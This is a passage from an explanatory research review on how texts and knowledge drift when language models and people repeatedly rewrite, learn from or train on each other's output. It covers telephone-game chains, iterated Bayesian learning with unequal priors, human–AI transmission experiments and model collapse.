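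Longer chains show whether texts that start out different end up alike. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave six models 20 human-written texts to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue. They ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination of model, task and text. At each step they measured the text's toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), positivity, length and difficulty (the years of schooling a reader would need).

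They describe the results with attractors, values towards which a property moves from many starting points. To find one, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value *y* from the initial value *x*:

y = I + s·x

If the slope *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to the value *I* / (1 − *s*). Perez and colleagues call 1 − *s* the attractor's strength. Suppose the line for difficulty were *y* = 9 + 0.25*x*. A text that needs 8 years of schooling would end at 11, one that needs 16 would end at 13, and one that needs 12 would stay at 12. The attractor would be at 12 years, with a strength of 0.75.

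Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. This means little more than that the line predicts less variety at the end than at the start, so the attractors' positions and strengths are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to almost nothing. Positivity changed little when models only rephrased. Texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B but longer with Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4o mini. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it.

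Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after fine-tuning to follow instructions, which helps separate the effect of human writing from that of post-training. Fine-tuning lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. It did not significantly move the attractor for toxicity, but it seemed to strengthen it. So the endpoint came partly from pretraining and partly from fine-tuning.

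A model's output after one step could be a poor guide to its output after many. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. Perez and colleagues avoid calling these endpoints priors because they doubt that language models have priors in the way that people do, but their measurements do not depend on whether models have them.

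### One hundred rewritings by a newer model

The experiments described so far used models from 2024 or earlier. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains with a newer Google model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They prompted each copy of the model to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent. For each starting text, they ran 100 chains of 100 steps each.

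| What Ghafouri and Ferrara measured | Original | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked details in a news article | 26 | 8.8 |
| Length of the article | 195 words | about 50 words |
| Gap in certainty between the most and least assertive of ten texts (scale of 0 to 10) | 4.81 | 0.60 |
| Viewpoints in a text about data privacy | 3 | 0.91 |
| Privacy texts that mention trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
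| Anxious posts that still read as anxious | 100% | 96% |
| Disgusted posts that still read as disgusted | 100% | 4% |

The article was about a plan to renovate three libraries in a city called Riverside. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and the texts were fairly stable after that. The city's name survived in every chain, whereas proper names tended to drop out of Bartlett's. Hedges such as "likely to increase" usually disappeared after a single step, and quotations and percentages lasted only a little longer.

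The ten texts on certainty all gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners, in wording that ranged from very tentative to absolutely sure. Their certainty scores moved towards about 4.4 from both above and below. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found a different pattern when five models repeatedly paraphrased medical texts. A growing share of the output expressed more certainty than the source, while the share that expressed less stayed below 15% for four of the five models. The two findings may be compatible, because a pull towards moderate certainty would mainly raise the certainty of the medical texts if most of them were cautious to begin with. Repeating the medical experiment with overconfident source texts would test this.

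Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested arguments about housing and about a controversial campus speaker. When a text contained several arguments, about 25% of the core ideas in the more persuasive ones survived, compared with 14% in the less persuasive ones. Neither side of the debates had a consistent advantage. Most of the gap disappeared when each argument went through a chain alone, so the less persuasive arguments lost more ideas mainly because they were competing with others for space.

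Some of the largest changes came after the chain had ended, when Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to pass the final message to a human reader. The number of facts hardly changed, but the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and most of the others now read as hopeful. A language model classified the tone of the posts. The 2023 version of ChatGPT had favoured negative details in another experiment, but that experiment used different texts and instructions, so the difference does not necessarily mean that newer models have lost that bias.

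Finally, people read either the original texts or the final versions from the chains, with about 200 participants for each type of content. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for the final version. Much of this difference reflects missing information. Only 1% of the second group could name the councillor who had opposed the plan. These readers did notice a gap, and rated the article as less informative. But readers found the sweetener texts more credible after the chain, with ratings on a seven-point scale rising from 3.8 to 4.4 for the tentative text and from 3.4 to 4.3 for the assertive one. The chains did not raise readers' willingness to use sweeteners or significantly change their support for the library plan.

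### How much of the drift comes from the instructions?

Gemini was told to pass on the important parts, so the article unsurprisingly shrank. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviews 576 studies that use groups of language models to simulate social behaviour, and argues that many of their findings likewise come from the instructions. Six language models checked the prompts and judged, on average, that about half steered the simulated people towards the expected result. That figure is quite uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Terra considered only 28% of the studies free of steering, while Gemini 3.7 Flash considered 73% free of it.

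The audit also reran a telephone game by Liu and colleagues, in which 15 simulated people passed on a message and were told to do so "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the message lost its original meaning significantly faster. The audit calls this result statistically indistinguishable from that of a chain told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the p-value of 0.079 is weak evidence that the two were the same. The rerun does show that simulated people can preserve a message well because the prompt asks them to.

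This objection is strongest when researchers use models as stand-ins for people. The audit exempts studies of how groups of machines behave in their own right from its principles, and this exemption covers much of the work by Perez and colleagues and by Ghafouri and Ferrara. In these studies, the instruction is one of the conditions that determine where a chain ends. People do ask models to summarise and rephrase, so the effects of those requests are worth knowing. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reviews other researchers' experiments with models that repeatedly process their own output, and likewise notes that the pattern of convergence can depend on the prompt.

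The instructions given to the models explain some of these results better than others. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked ChatGPT to make the stories shorter, which explains the loss of detail but not why threats and gossip survived. Gemini's instruction explains much of the shortening, but not why tentative and assertive texts ended up almost equally certain. The instructions are more likely to have affected the results of the coin experiments. Cui and Yu, following Zhu and Griffiths's prompts, told the models to "evaluate the bias in a coin", which suggests that there is a bias to find.

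A model may also recognise an experiment and produce the result associated with it. When the auditors showed six recent models the instructions from the 576 studies, the models identified the purpose in 65% of cases. An earlier check with older models gave 51%, but it covered only 39 papers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. As one remedy, the audit suggests using models trained only on historical text, which cannot describe experiments invented later. That would work less well for the telephone game, because a model trained on text up to 1950 could still have Bartlett's book in its training data.

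## Whose expectations win when people and models teach each other?

Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of learners with the same prior settles at that prior. People and language models have different priors, and in simulations a chain containing both often settles closer to the learners whose expectations are hardest to change. The outcome can differ when learners see how well others perform and choose whom to copy.

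### Strong and weak priors in one chain

In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains of people learning a grammatical rule, such as a way of forming plurals, that speakers follow in only some sentences. Each learner hears ten sentences, estimates how often the rule applies and produces ten new sentences for the next learner. The learners are Beta-binomial, so they add prior counts to the real ones, but here the prior counts for and against the rule differ. Half of the learners have a strong prior against the rule, Beta(1, 10), and behave as if they had already heard 11 sentences, only one of which followed it. The other half have a weak prior in favour of the rule, Beta(2, 1), and behave as if they had heard three sentences, two of which followed it.

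The share of sentences that follow the rule settles at 9% in a chain of only strong learners and 67% in a chain of only weak learners. Each figure is the average of the learners' priors, as the theorem predicts. A chain with equal numbers of both settles at 27%, below the two groups' average of 38%. In this mixed chain, the weak learners follow the rule in 36% of their sentences, 31 percentage points less than among themselves. The strong learners follow it in 17.5%, only about 8 points more than among themselves.

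The weak learners move further because their prior counts for only three sentences, against ten new ones. The new sentences get 77% of the weight (10/13) in their estimate, compared with 48% (10/21) for the strong learners. Two learners can therefore hear the same sentences, both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and still influence the chain by very different amounts.

A small minority with strong expectations can shift the whole population. In another simulation, 95% of the learners had a flat prior and 5% had a Beta(100, 1) prior, which overwhelmingly favours the rule. On average, the population expected the rule to be followed 52% of the time, but the chain ended up following it almost 80% of the time. When learners instead chose the most probable frequency, nearly everyone adopted the rule by the hundredth step. A learner with a flat prior who chooses this way reproduces the proportion they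 heard, so the majority does not reverse the minority's shift towards the rule.

Differences between learners' priors do not always distort the average belief. Navarro and colleagues also simulated populations in which every learner had a different prior, under six combinations of assumptions. In five of them, the chain's average belief stayed close to the average prior. It shifted substantially only when the extreme opinions lay mostly on one side and the extremists were also the most confident. In all six, the chain reduced the differences between learners.

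Navarro and colleagues found a similar pull towards the strongest biases in chains they assembled from Australians' and Americans' answers to questions about Australian politics. They also found it in a simulated jury, where jurors who ignored their neighbours' votes influenced those who didn't. None of these learners is a language model, but the argument requires only that some learners give new data less weight than others do.

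### A person and a model taking turns

Navarro and colleagues mix the two kinds of learner at random, but in the human–model loop people and models take turns. The calculation below, which is original to this report, extends their simulation to strict alternation.

Suppose the person's prior is worth A_H examples, a_H of which follow the rule, and the model's is worth A_M examples, a_M of which follow it. Each passes n examples to the other. Write m_H and m_M for the long-run share of the person's and the model's examples that follow the rule. On average, n·m_M of the examples that reach the person follow it, so

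m_H = (a_H + n·m_M) / (A_H + n)

m_M = (a_M + n·m_H) / (A_M + n)

Putting the second equation into the first and solving for m_H gives

m_H = [a_H(A_M + n) + n·a_M] / [(A_H + n)(A_M + n) − n²]

The formula for the model is the same with H and M exchanged. If n is 10 and the person has the weak prior from the grammar simulation while the model has the strong one, the person ends up at 52/173 (30%) and the model at 33/173 (19%). The person has moved 37 points from their prior, and the model has moved 10. If the person had the strong prior and the model the weak one, the two results would be swapped.

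| Examples passed each way | Person (weak prior) | Model (strong prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 9% |
| 1 | 53% | 13% |
| 10 | 30% | 19% |
| 100 | 22% | 21% |
| No limit | 21% | 21% |

As n grows, both approach (a_H + a_M) / (A_H + A_M), which here is 3/14, or 21%. A single learner who pooled the two sets of imaginary examples would expect the same share. The model's prior accounts for 11 of the 14 imaginary examples, so it has almost four times as much influence as the person's.

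The bottleneck affects where the chain settles here, although it does not when all learners have the same prior and sample from the posterior. With a narrow bottleneck, each side largely keeps its own expectations, and with a wide one, the weaker side adopts something close to the stronger side's. Navarro and colleagues found the same in a simulation where learners passed on numerical judgements. For the population with 5% extremists, the same method gives a long-run share of 61% if learners pass on ten sentences and 78% if they pass on 100, so more communication does not protect a flexible majority from a stubborn minority.

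The person and the model may also take in different numbers of examples. If the person remembers only half of the model's examples, this has exactly the same effect on them as doubling their prior counts, so forgetting makes their expectations harder to change.

The calculation also covers a model that takes turns with many different people. If their priors are equally strong but point in different directions, they affect the long-run result only through the average of their prior counts. The model brings the same bias to every turn, so the chain settles between the model's expectations and those of the average person.

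### Is the person or the model harder to move?

No one has made general measurements of how strong people's priors are relative to models', and experiments in which people and models work together have produced conflicting results.

An experiment with invented languages suggests that people's expectations are harder to change than a model's. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) used 27 pictures that varied in shape, colour and number of objects. Each picture started with a random label, as in the alien-language experiment by Kirby and colleagues. Fifteen pairs were two people, 15 were two copies of the language model Llama 3 70B, and 15 were a person and a copy of Llama. Both partners learned the labels of 15 pictures, then took turns naming a picture for the other to pick out of four.

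The copies of Llama often used the same label for several pictures. In a final test, 62% of their labels were distinct, compared with 84% for pairs of people, whose labels were also shorter. In both distinctness and length, the labels of mixed pairs were closer to those of people than to those of models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that Llama was the more flexible partner. They had told the participants they were playing with another person, and nine of the 15 paired with Llama believed it, so a general distrust of machines probably does not explain the result.

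People may have shaped the languages partly because they could not remember the labels they had learned and had to make up new ones. After training, they recognised the right label about half of the time and reproduced only 10% of the labels exactly. Llama had the list in its prompt, so it recognised 97% and reproduced 45%. By the calculation above, a partner who takes in fewer examples behaves like one with a stronger prior. Llama probably also had few firm expectations about what a string such as *watopo* should mean.

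*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) suggests the opposite for stories. The study arranged participants on grids of 25 positions. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at each position chose a story from a neighbouring position, elaborated on it creatively and passed it on. Every grid started with the same story about a man called John, who cannot find his door key because his cat is playing with it inside the house.

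When all the participants were people, "John", "cat" and "keys" remained in the stories to the end. When all of them were copies of GPT-4o, the original elements disappeared, words such as "dreams", "danced" and "celestial" became common, and many stories shifted to outer space. Stories from a grid that mixed people with GPT-4o fell between the two. Compared with people, GPT-4o gave more weight to its own habits and less to the story in front of it, so in the terms of the calculation it had the stronger prior. Shiiku and colleagues also consider that GPT-4o may have understood the task differently. Participants were asked to add their own details and ideas, which a person might take as a request to develop John's story and the model as permission to replace it.

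The mixed grid also shows that combining two kinds of learner doesn't have to make their output more uniform. The stories on the GPT-4o grid were the most varied at first but became more alike, while the mixed grid started with much less variety and ended with the most. Each condition had only one grid, which produced 625 stories from 25 positions over 25 rounds, so chance could explain some of the difference. But a larger study, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI participants, also found the greatest variety in mixed networks. The people in those networks wrote more varied stories than people in networks without AI.

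This is consistent with the calculation. One short story is a narrow bottleneck, and in the table, a person and a model who exchange a single example stay 40 points apart. People and GPT-4o may have kept taking the stories in different directions because neither saw enough of the other's work to adopt the other's habits. We don't know whether the variety would last if they exchanged far more text.

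The strength of a model's prior also depends on the stage of the loop. A user can change a model's answer in one conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. When a developer trains a new model from scratch, the training data mixes text that carries the old model's habits with everything people have written. One person may therefore have little lasting influence on a model, even though the model depends almost entirely on what people write as a group.

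### Who has the last word

The table gives two long-run averages because the result depends on who contributed last. When each gives the other ten examples, the rule appears in 30% of the person's sentences and 19% of the model's, although both belong to the same chain. An experiment on writing shows a similar effect of position.

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided short-story writing into six steps: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo carried out each step. Together, 333 people and the model produced 427 stories. To measure variety, the researchers converted each story into numbers that represent its meaning and calculated the distances between stories written for the same prompt.

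This measure averaged 0.53 when people did everything and 0.19 when GPT-4 Turbo did. Some of the model's chains about a conscious AI independently produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats the AI as compensation for losing his daughter. But readers rated the model's stories as more creative than people's (5.10 versus 4.35 on a seven-point scale).

Li, Hu and colleagues then gave people one role in the chain and GPT-4 Turbo the rest. The final stories scored 0.40 for variety when people revised, 0.36 when they wrote the plan, 0.28 when they wrote the draft and 0.21 when they only wrote the reviews. When people revised, no model changed the text afterwards. People's reviews had little effect because the model did the rewriting.

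At the draft stage, stories based on a human plan and stories drafted by a person were about equally varied, but later rounds of AI revision removed almost twice as much variety from the human drafts (0.076 against 0.04). Li, Hu and colleagues link this to how the model edits. They had another language model classify the changes in the chains written entirely by people or entirely by GPT-4 Turbo. About 44% of GPT-4 Turbo's operations were paraphrases, and it also often added detail. People more often dropped parts of the story or turned them into something else. A human plan mostly determines the plot, which the model tends to keep, while a human draft also contains the person's wording, which the model tends to replace.

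Whether people or the model are harder to influence can therefore differ between parts of the same text. As an editor, GPT-4 Turbo kept other writers' plots but replaced their phrasing with its own. When it had to invent plots, it repeatedly produced similar ones. These results come from an old model, four prompts and about 24 chains per condition, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. The effect of position in the chain is probably more general, because whoever edits last can undo any earlier change.

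### Choosing whom to copy

In the chains described so far, a learner's influence depends mainly on how strong their prior is and when they contribute. In everyday life, people also choose whom to learn from, and often prefer someone visibly successful. Two experiments on a similar puzzle show what happens with and without this choice.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) used a puzzle in which a player makes eight moves around a network of six points. Each move wins or loses a fixed number of points. People tend to avoid a route that starts with a large loss, even if larger gains follow. Each player watched the previous player's route, saw its score and then had 15 seconds to enter their own route. In half of the 1,600 chains, an algorithm that would accept early losses replaced the second player.

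In puzzles where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than people in the same position in human-only chains. For the next person, the advantage was about 13 points and no longer statistically significant, and there was no sign of it further down the chain. People copied fewer moves from the algorithm than from a person with an equally good score, although they did not know which they were watching. They were also less likely to copy a person's route if it contained large losses. The algorithm's solution was better, but people gradually dropped it because it conflicted with their expectations of a good route.

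In that experiment, the algorithm appeared only once. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues also simulated chains that mixed people and algorithms at random throughout. In puzzles that suited the algorithm, the mixed chains' performance settled between that of human-only and algorithm-only chains. Mixed chains are closer to the human–model loop, in which models contribute repeatedly. Under those conditions, a model's influence can last even if people resist it at every step.

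The later experiment let people choose. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,155 participants and formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. The players made ten moves through a network to collect points. Always taking the best immediate reward earned at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points, which opened up moves worth 400 points each and a total of up to 2,650.

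In 15 of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. They were small neural networks, not language models, and had never seen how people play. They had learned the game in about five minutes by trial and error on 1,000 practice networks. All players in later generations were people. Each saw the average scores of five randomly chosen players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. They knew that some might be machines, but not which ones. They watched and repeated that player's moves, tried the same networks themselves, and then recorded solutions to new networks for the next generation.

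In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used the machines' strategy in every later generation. In the other six, at least one person learned it directly from the machines, but the strategy later died out. Only one of the 15 human-only populations found the strategy, where one member discovered it and four others learned it.

Every network that people in the mixed populations played was new, so they were not just memorising moves. In each generation, about 30% to 50% of them also described the strategy in writing, although the next generation would not read the descriptions. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues take this as evidence that people had understood the strategy.

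How participants chose their teachers explains much of the spread. Across the experiment, 87% of participants chose the player with the highest score. In the first generation that could learn from machines, 90% chose a machine. By the last generation, every player's line of teachers led back to a machine rather than to a person from the first generation.

A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose only one of the eight players in a generation knows the better strategy. If each of the next eight players copied someone at random, one of them on average would watch that player, and the expected number who know the strategy would shrink unless everyone who watched it learned it. If each learner instead sees the scores of five players and copies the highest scorer, the best player has a five-in-eight chance of being among those five, so on average five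 of the next eight will watch the better strategy. The expected number who know it then stays level or grows as long as at least a fifth of those who watch it learn it. Even with choice, a strategy can die out by bad luck in such a small population, as it did in six of the 15.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to have a lasting effect on human practice. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, able to learn it and pass it on, and able to see that it works better. The range of discoveries that meet these conditions can be narrow. In their pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help and could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. In computer simulations, good strategies also failed to spread when learners paid too little attention to performance or when scores were too noisy to be reliable.

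The experiment with people met all three conditions without varying them separately, so the evidence that each is necessary comes mainly from the simulations. The comparison with the 2022 experiment is suggestive but not conclusive, because the earlier participants differed in more than having no choice of teacher. They also had less time, learned from a single solution instead of several, and met a different kind of algorithm. The comparison does show that a bias against losses does not always eliminate a strategy that involves them.

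In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) built selection into a word-guessing task. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess they saw a score for how close it was in meaning. After ten guesses, the best guess and its score went to the next player. Each game had ten players, and in mixed games each player was either a person or Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen at random.

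The mixed games had the highest average score, 88, compared with 65 when all the players were Gemini. Gemini almost always guessed words close to the one it received, so its games often got stuck. When the word was "compass", for example, the guesses stayed close to musical instruments. People were more likely to try something unrelated if the score was low. Games with only people caught up with the mixed ones by the last two rounds, so mixing mainly helped games improve sooner. Games that mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 73, which was better than either model alone but well below the games that included people.

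Gemini's scores rose considerably when it played with people, while people's scores were much the same with or without Gemini. The model may have adapted more than people did, but a player who stays close to the previous best guess will also score higher whenever that guess is better, without changing how it plays. Gemini also used more varied words in the mixed games, but that could result from receiving more varied guesses. The clearer finding is that selection combined the strengths of people and Gemini by keeping good guesses and dropping bad ones, whoever made them.

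This kind of selection depends on a score that people can see and trust. A programmer can run a model's code, and a chess player can try a model's opening and win or lose. Someone who reads that a footbridge dates from 1821 gets no such score and may instead judge the source by how clear or confident it sounds. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, readers found texts about sweeteners more credible after Gemini had rewritten them 100 times. If people choose whom to copy by how credible they sound, they may favor a model's version even when it is no more accurate.

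## How does repeated training lose rare knowledge?

When a developer trains each model on the output of the one before, rare items can disappear by chance, even if no model is biased against them. Each model's output is a finite sample of what it could produce, so it can miss a rare item entirely. If the next model learns only from that sample, it cannot learn the missing item.

### The arithmetic of sampling

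Suppose a word makes up a share *p* of everything a model writes, and the next model trains on *N* words of that output. Each word in the sample is some other word with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that the sample misses the word altogether is

(1 − p)^N

If a word makes up one in every 10,000 words, a sample of 10,000 words contains it once on average but has a 37% chance of missing it. That chance falls to 5% if the sample contains the word three times on average, and to below one in 20,000 if it contains the word ten times on average.

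Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that a word's expected share stays the same from one round to the next. Of the words expected to appear once in a sample, about 37% do not appear, 37% appear once and 26% appear more often, which balances the losses. A word that falls from two copies to one can recover later, but a word that falls to zero cannot, because a model that estimates probabilities by counting gives an unseen word a probability of zero.

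In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that the time to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of times it appears in the original data. Their formula gives the following approximate chances of survival.

| Copies in the original data | Still present after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
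| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

If models repeated facts at the same rate as those facts appear in their training text, the lock-keeper's date for the footbridge would belong in the top row, because it appears on only one page. The date on the plaque appears on a few dozen pages and would be much less likely to be lost. A larger collection of text helps the lock-keeper's date only if it contains more pages with that date.

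Phrases are rarer than the words in them, so they tend to disappear sooner. Riis studied n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. When a sequence of words has disappeared from the data, the model predicts from a shorter sequence instead, and its text becomes more generic even though every word in the lost sequence is still available.

### The same loss in a bell curve

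Measured quantities lose variety too. Take a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (a measure of its spread). In each round, draw *n* values from the current curve, fit a new curve to them, and use that curve for the next round. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Their average squared distance from the true mean would be σ², but their own mean misses the true one by an average squared distance of σ²/*n*, so the estimate is too small by that amount:

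E[σ²_{t+1}] = (1 − 1/n) σ²_t

With 100 values per round, the curve loses on average 1% of its variance each time, and 37% remains after 100 rounds.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the average variance constant. But Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in practically every chain. To see why, take a simpler case in which each round is equally likely to cut the variance by half or raise it by half. The average stays the same, but one cut and one rise leave only 75% of the original variance. Most long chains have about as many cuts as rises, so their variance shrinks. In a very small number of chains it grows enormously, which keeps the average up.

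### Drift with and without a prior

Geneticists call this kind of random change in frequencies genetic drift. Riis proves that retraining a model of word frequencies only on its own output is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift. Blythe (2011) explains in a review of models of language change that drift without mutation ends with a single surviving variant. Each variant's chance of being the survivor equals its original share.

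Griffiths and Kalish's chains end differently, with every hypothesis keeping its prior share in the long run. Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, connected the two by showing that a prior acts like mutation. For the Beta-binomial learner, who hears the first of two names *k* times out of *n* and adds *a* imaginary examples of each, the average estimate can be rewritten as

(k + a) / (n + 2a) = [n / (n + 2a)] · (k / n) + [2a / (n + 2a)] · (1/2)

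On average, this learner copies what they heard with probability *n* / (*n* + 2*a*) and otherwise picks one of the two names at random. This random choice is the mutation, and it can bring back a name nobody has used for generations. With ten examples, the prior that best fitted the invented names (*a* = 0.026) gives a mutation rate of 0.5%, while the prior for coin flips (*a* = 4.38) gives 47%. This is why one name took over in the first experiment but most chains of coin predictions moved towards an even split. With no prior, *a* is zero, so there is no mutation and a lost name never returns.

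The description that fits a language model depends on where each round of training starts. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) compared several arrangements. In the simplest, a trigram model trained on its own output for 12 rounds, starting from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. A trigram model predicts each word mainly from the previous two. The model lost about four in five of its rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common). A simulation of pure drift, which was not fitted to the results, predicted the share of rare words that remained in every round to within 0.03.

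Le then used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and restarted it from its pretrained weights in every round. After ten rounds, its training text still contained 59% of the rare words, compared with the 33% expected from drift alone. This is probably because the pretrained weights hold words that are missing from the latest data, acting as a source of mutation. But they can restore only what the model learned in pretraining, so restarting will not bring back 1811 if the lock-keeper's page was never in the pretraining data.

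A model that starts from random weights has no such reserve, and it can add errors. A small model that wrote letter by letter kept only 4% of its rare words after six rounds. It lost them much faster than sampling alone would explain because it misspelled most of them in the first round.

If a developer instead continues training from the previous round's weights, the prior changes along the chain, and neither description fits well. In Le's tests with 30% new human text per round, continuing made rare words in recent research abstracts harder to predict than restarting did, and the gap was still growing when the tests ended. With a set of invented facts that never changed, continuing led to 65% of questions being answered correctly, compared with 19% after restarts, because each round added facts to those the weights already held.

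### The founding experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early model collapse, in which a model loses information about the tail of the data distribution, from late model collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. Besides sampling error, they identify two causes: a model may be unable to represent the data accurately, and the training procedure may introduce errors.

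The main experiment fine-tuned OPT-125m on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The text was split into 64-token blocks, and the model wrote the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations became the training data for the next model, and so on for several rounds. The whole experiment was repeated five times.

They measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 when the training data kept none of the original text, and rose less when it kept a tenth. OPT-125m scored 115 before any fine-tuning, so even the later models had learned a good deal about Wikipedia from model output.

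The text itself changed more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture. The model from the fifth round listed languages, and the one from the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the rounds, the models produced more text that the first model rated highly probable, along with some that it would almost never have produced. The output also repeated many phrases. To rule out repetition as the cause of the collapse, Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a penalty for repeating, and the perplexity doubled.

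The experiment doesn't isolate the loss caused by sampling. The models wrote with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This removes rare text faster than chance would, but every prompt came from the original articles, so some human text guided the output in each round. In Le's version, OPT-125m wrote without prompts and drew its words at random, and perplexity rose from 47 to 102 in ten rounds. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which feature caused the difference in results.

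### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Whether the Wikipedia result counts as model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers.

Three of the definitions concern a model's average error on real data. One requires a catastrophic rise, another any rise, and the third a rise without limit. Four concern the range of the model's output, and are met when variety shrinks to nothing, when whole groups of cases vanish or blur together, when rare cases disappear, or when the model produces things that real data would not contain. The last concerns whether additional data still improves a model at the usual rate.

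In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, perplexity levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the rare cases did not disappear, and that the result counts as model collapse only because the later models wrote text that the first would never have produced. Their point about rare cases is debatable, because output that concentrates more and more on probable text is what one would expect if rare cases were disappearing.

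Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from a single graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed level. Alemohammad and colleagues, who produced the graph, called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

Averages over many chains cause further confusion. Shumailov and colleagues prove that a repeatedly refitted bell curve moves, on average, ever further from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growing distance comes from the drifting mean, not the shrinking variance. In almost every chain, though, the mean stops drifting once the variance is close to zero, and the average distance keeps growing only because of the few chains whose variance has grown. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*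 (2025) and *Context Collapse* (2026) both argue for judging what happens in a single chain. This seems right for language models, since a developer trains only one series of models.

Schaeffer and colleagues' best argument against alarm is that total collapse would take a long time. In the word-counting model, the number of rounds before only one item remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. With the text that now exists, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything close to total collapse. But in the same model, a word with one expected copy has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round, so the lock-keeper's date could be gone long before the language as a whole degrades. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that real rare data will be lost, and say it is unclear how much or how fast. Their other main objection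 is that many experiments discard all earlier human data after each round, which developers do not do.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of "model collapse". *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still defines it as a fall in performance and calls it generally irreversible. For the human–model loop, the most useful definition is the loss of rare cases, because a model can keep a good average score while losing facts that few people ask about.

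### Which parts of language go first

Guo and colleagues examined what happens to grammar, which a count of missing words does not measure. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with 7 billion weights each, and started with 50,000 passages of 100 to 300 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. In each of ten rounds, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model again on these continuations. They ran every condition five times with different random seeds.

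The study tracked 50 types of English construction. By the tenth round, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter had kept 88%. Constructions that depend on the context of a conversation, such as rhetorical questions and clefts ("It was Mary who called"), lasted an average of 4.2 rounds. Passives, comparatives and similar forms lasted an average of 6.1 rounds, and basic sentence patterns lasted 8.7.

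Irregular verb forms fell by 43% overall. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third round, but after ten rounds "went" still appeared in 94% of the places that called for it. German and Turkish also became more regular. In Dowman and colleagues' simulated languages, irregular forms had also survived mainly among frequent meanings.

The way the models generated text probably explains these losses better than chance does. Even a fairly rare construction should occur hundreds of times in 50,000 passages, and by the formula from Suresh and colleagues, a construction that frequent is extremely unlikely to disappear by chance within ten rounds. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which favours probable words, and excluded the least likely words at each step, which together made up the last 5% of the probability. Both settings reduce the chance of rare forms appearing in every round.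 The base model's preferences, which stayed the same throughout, could have added to the effect.

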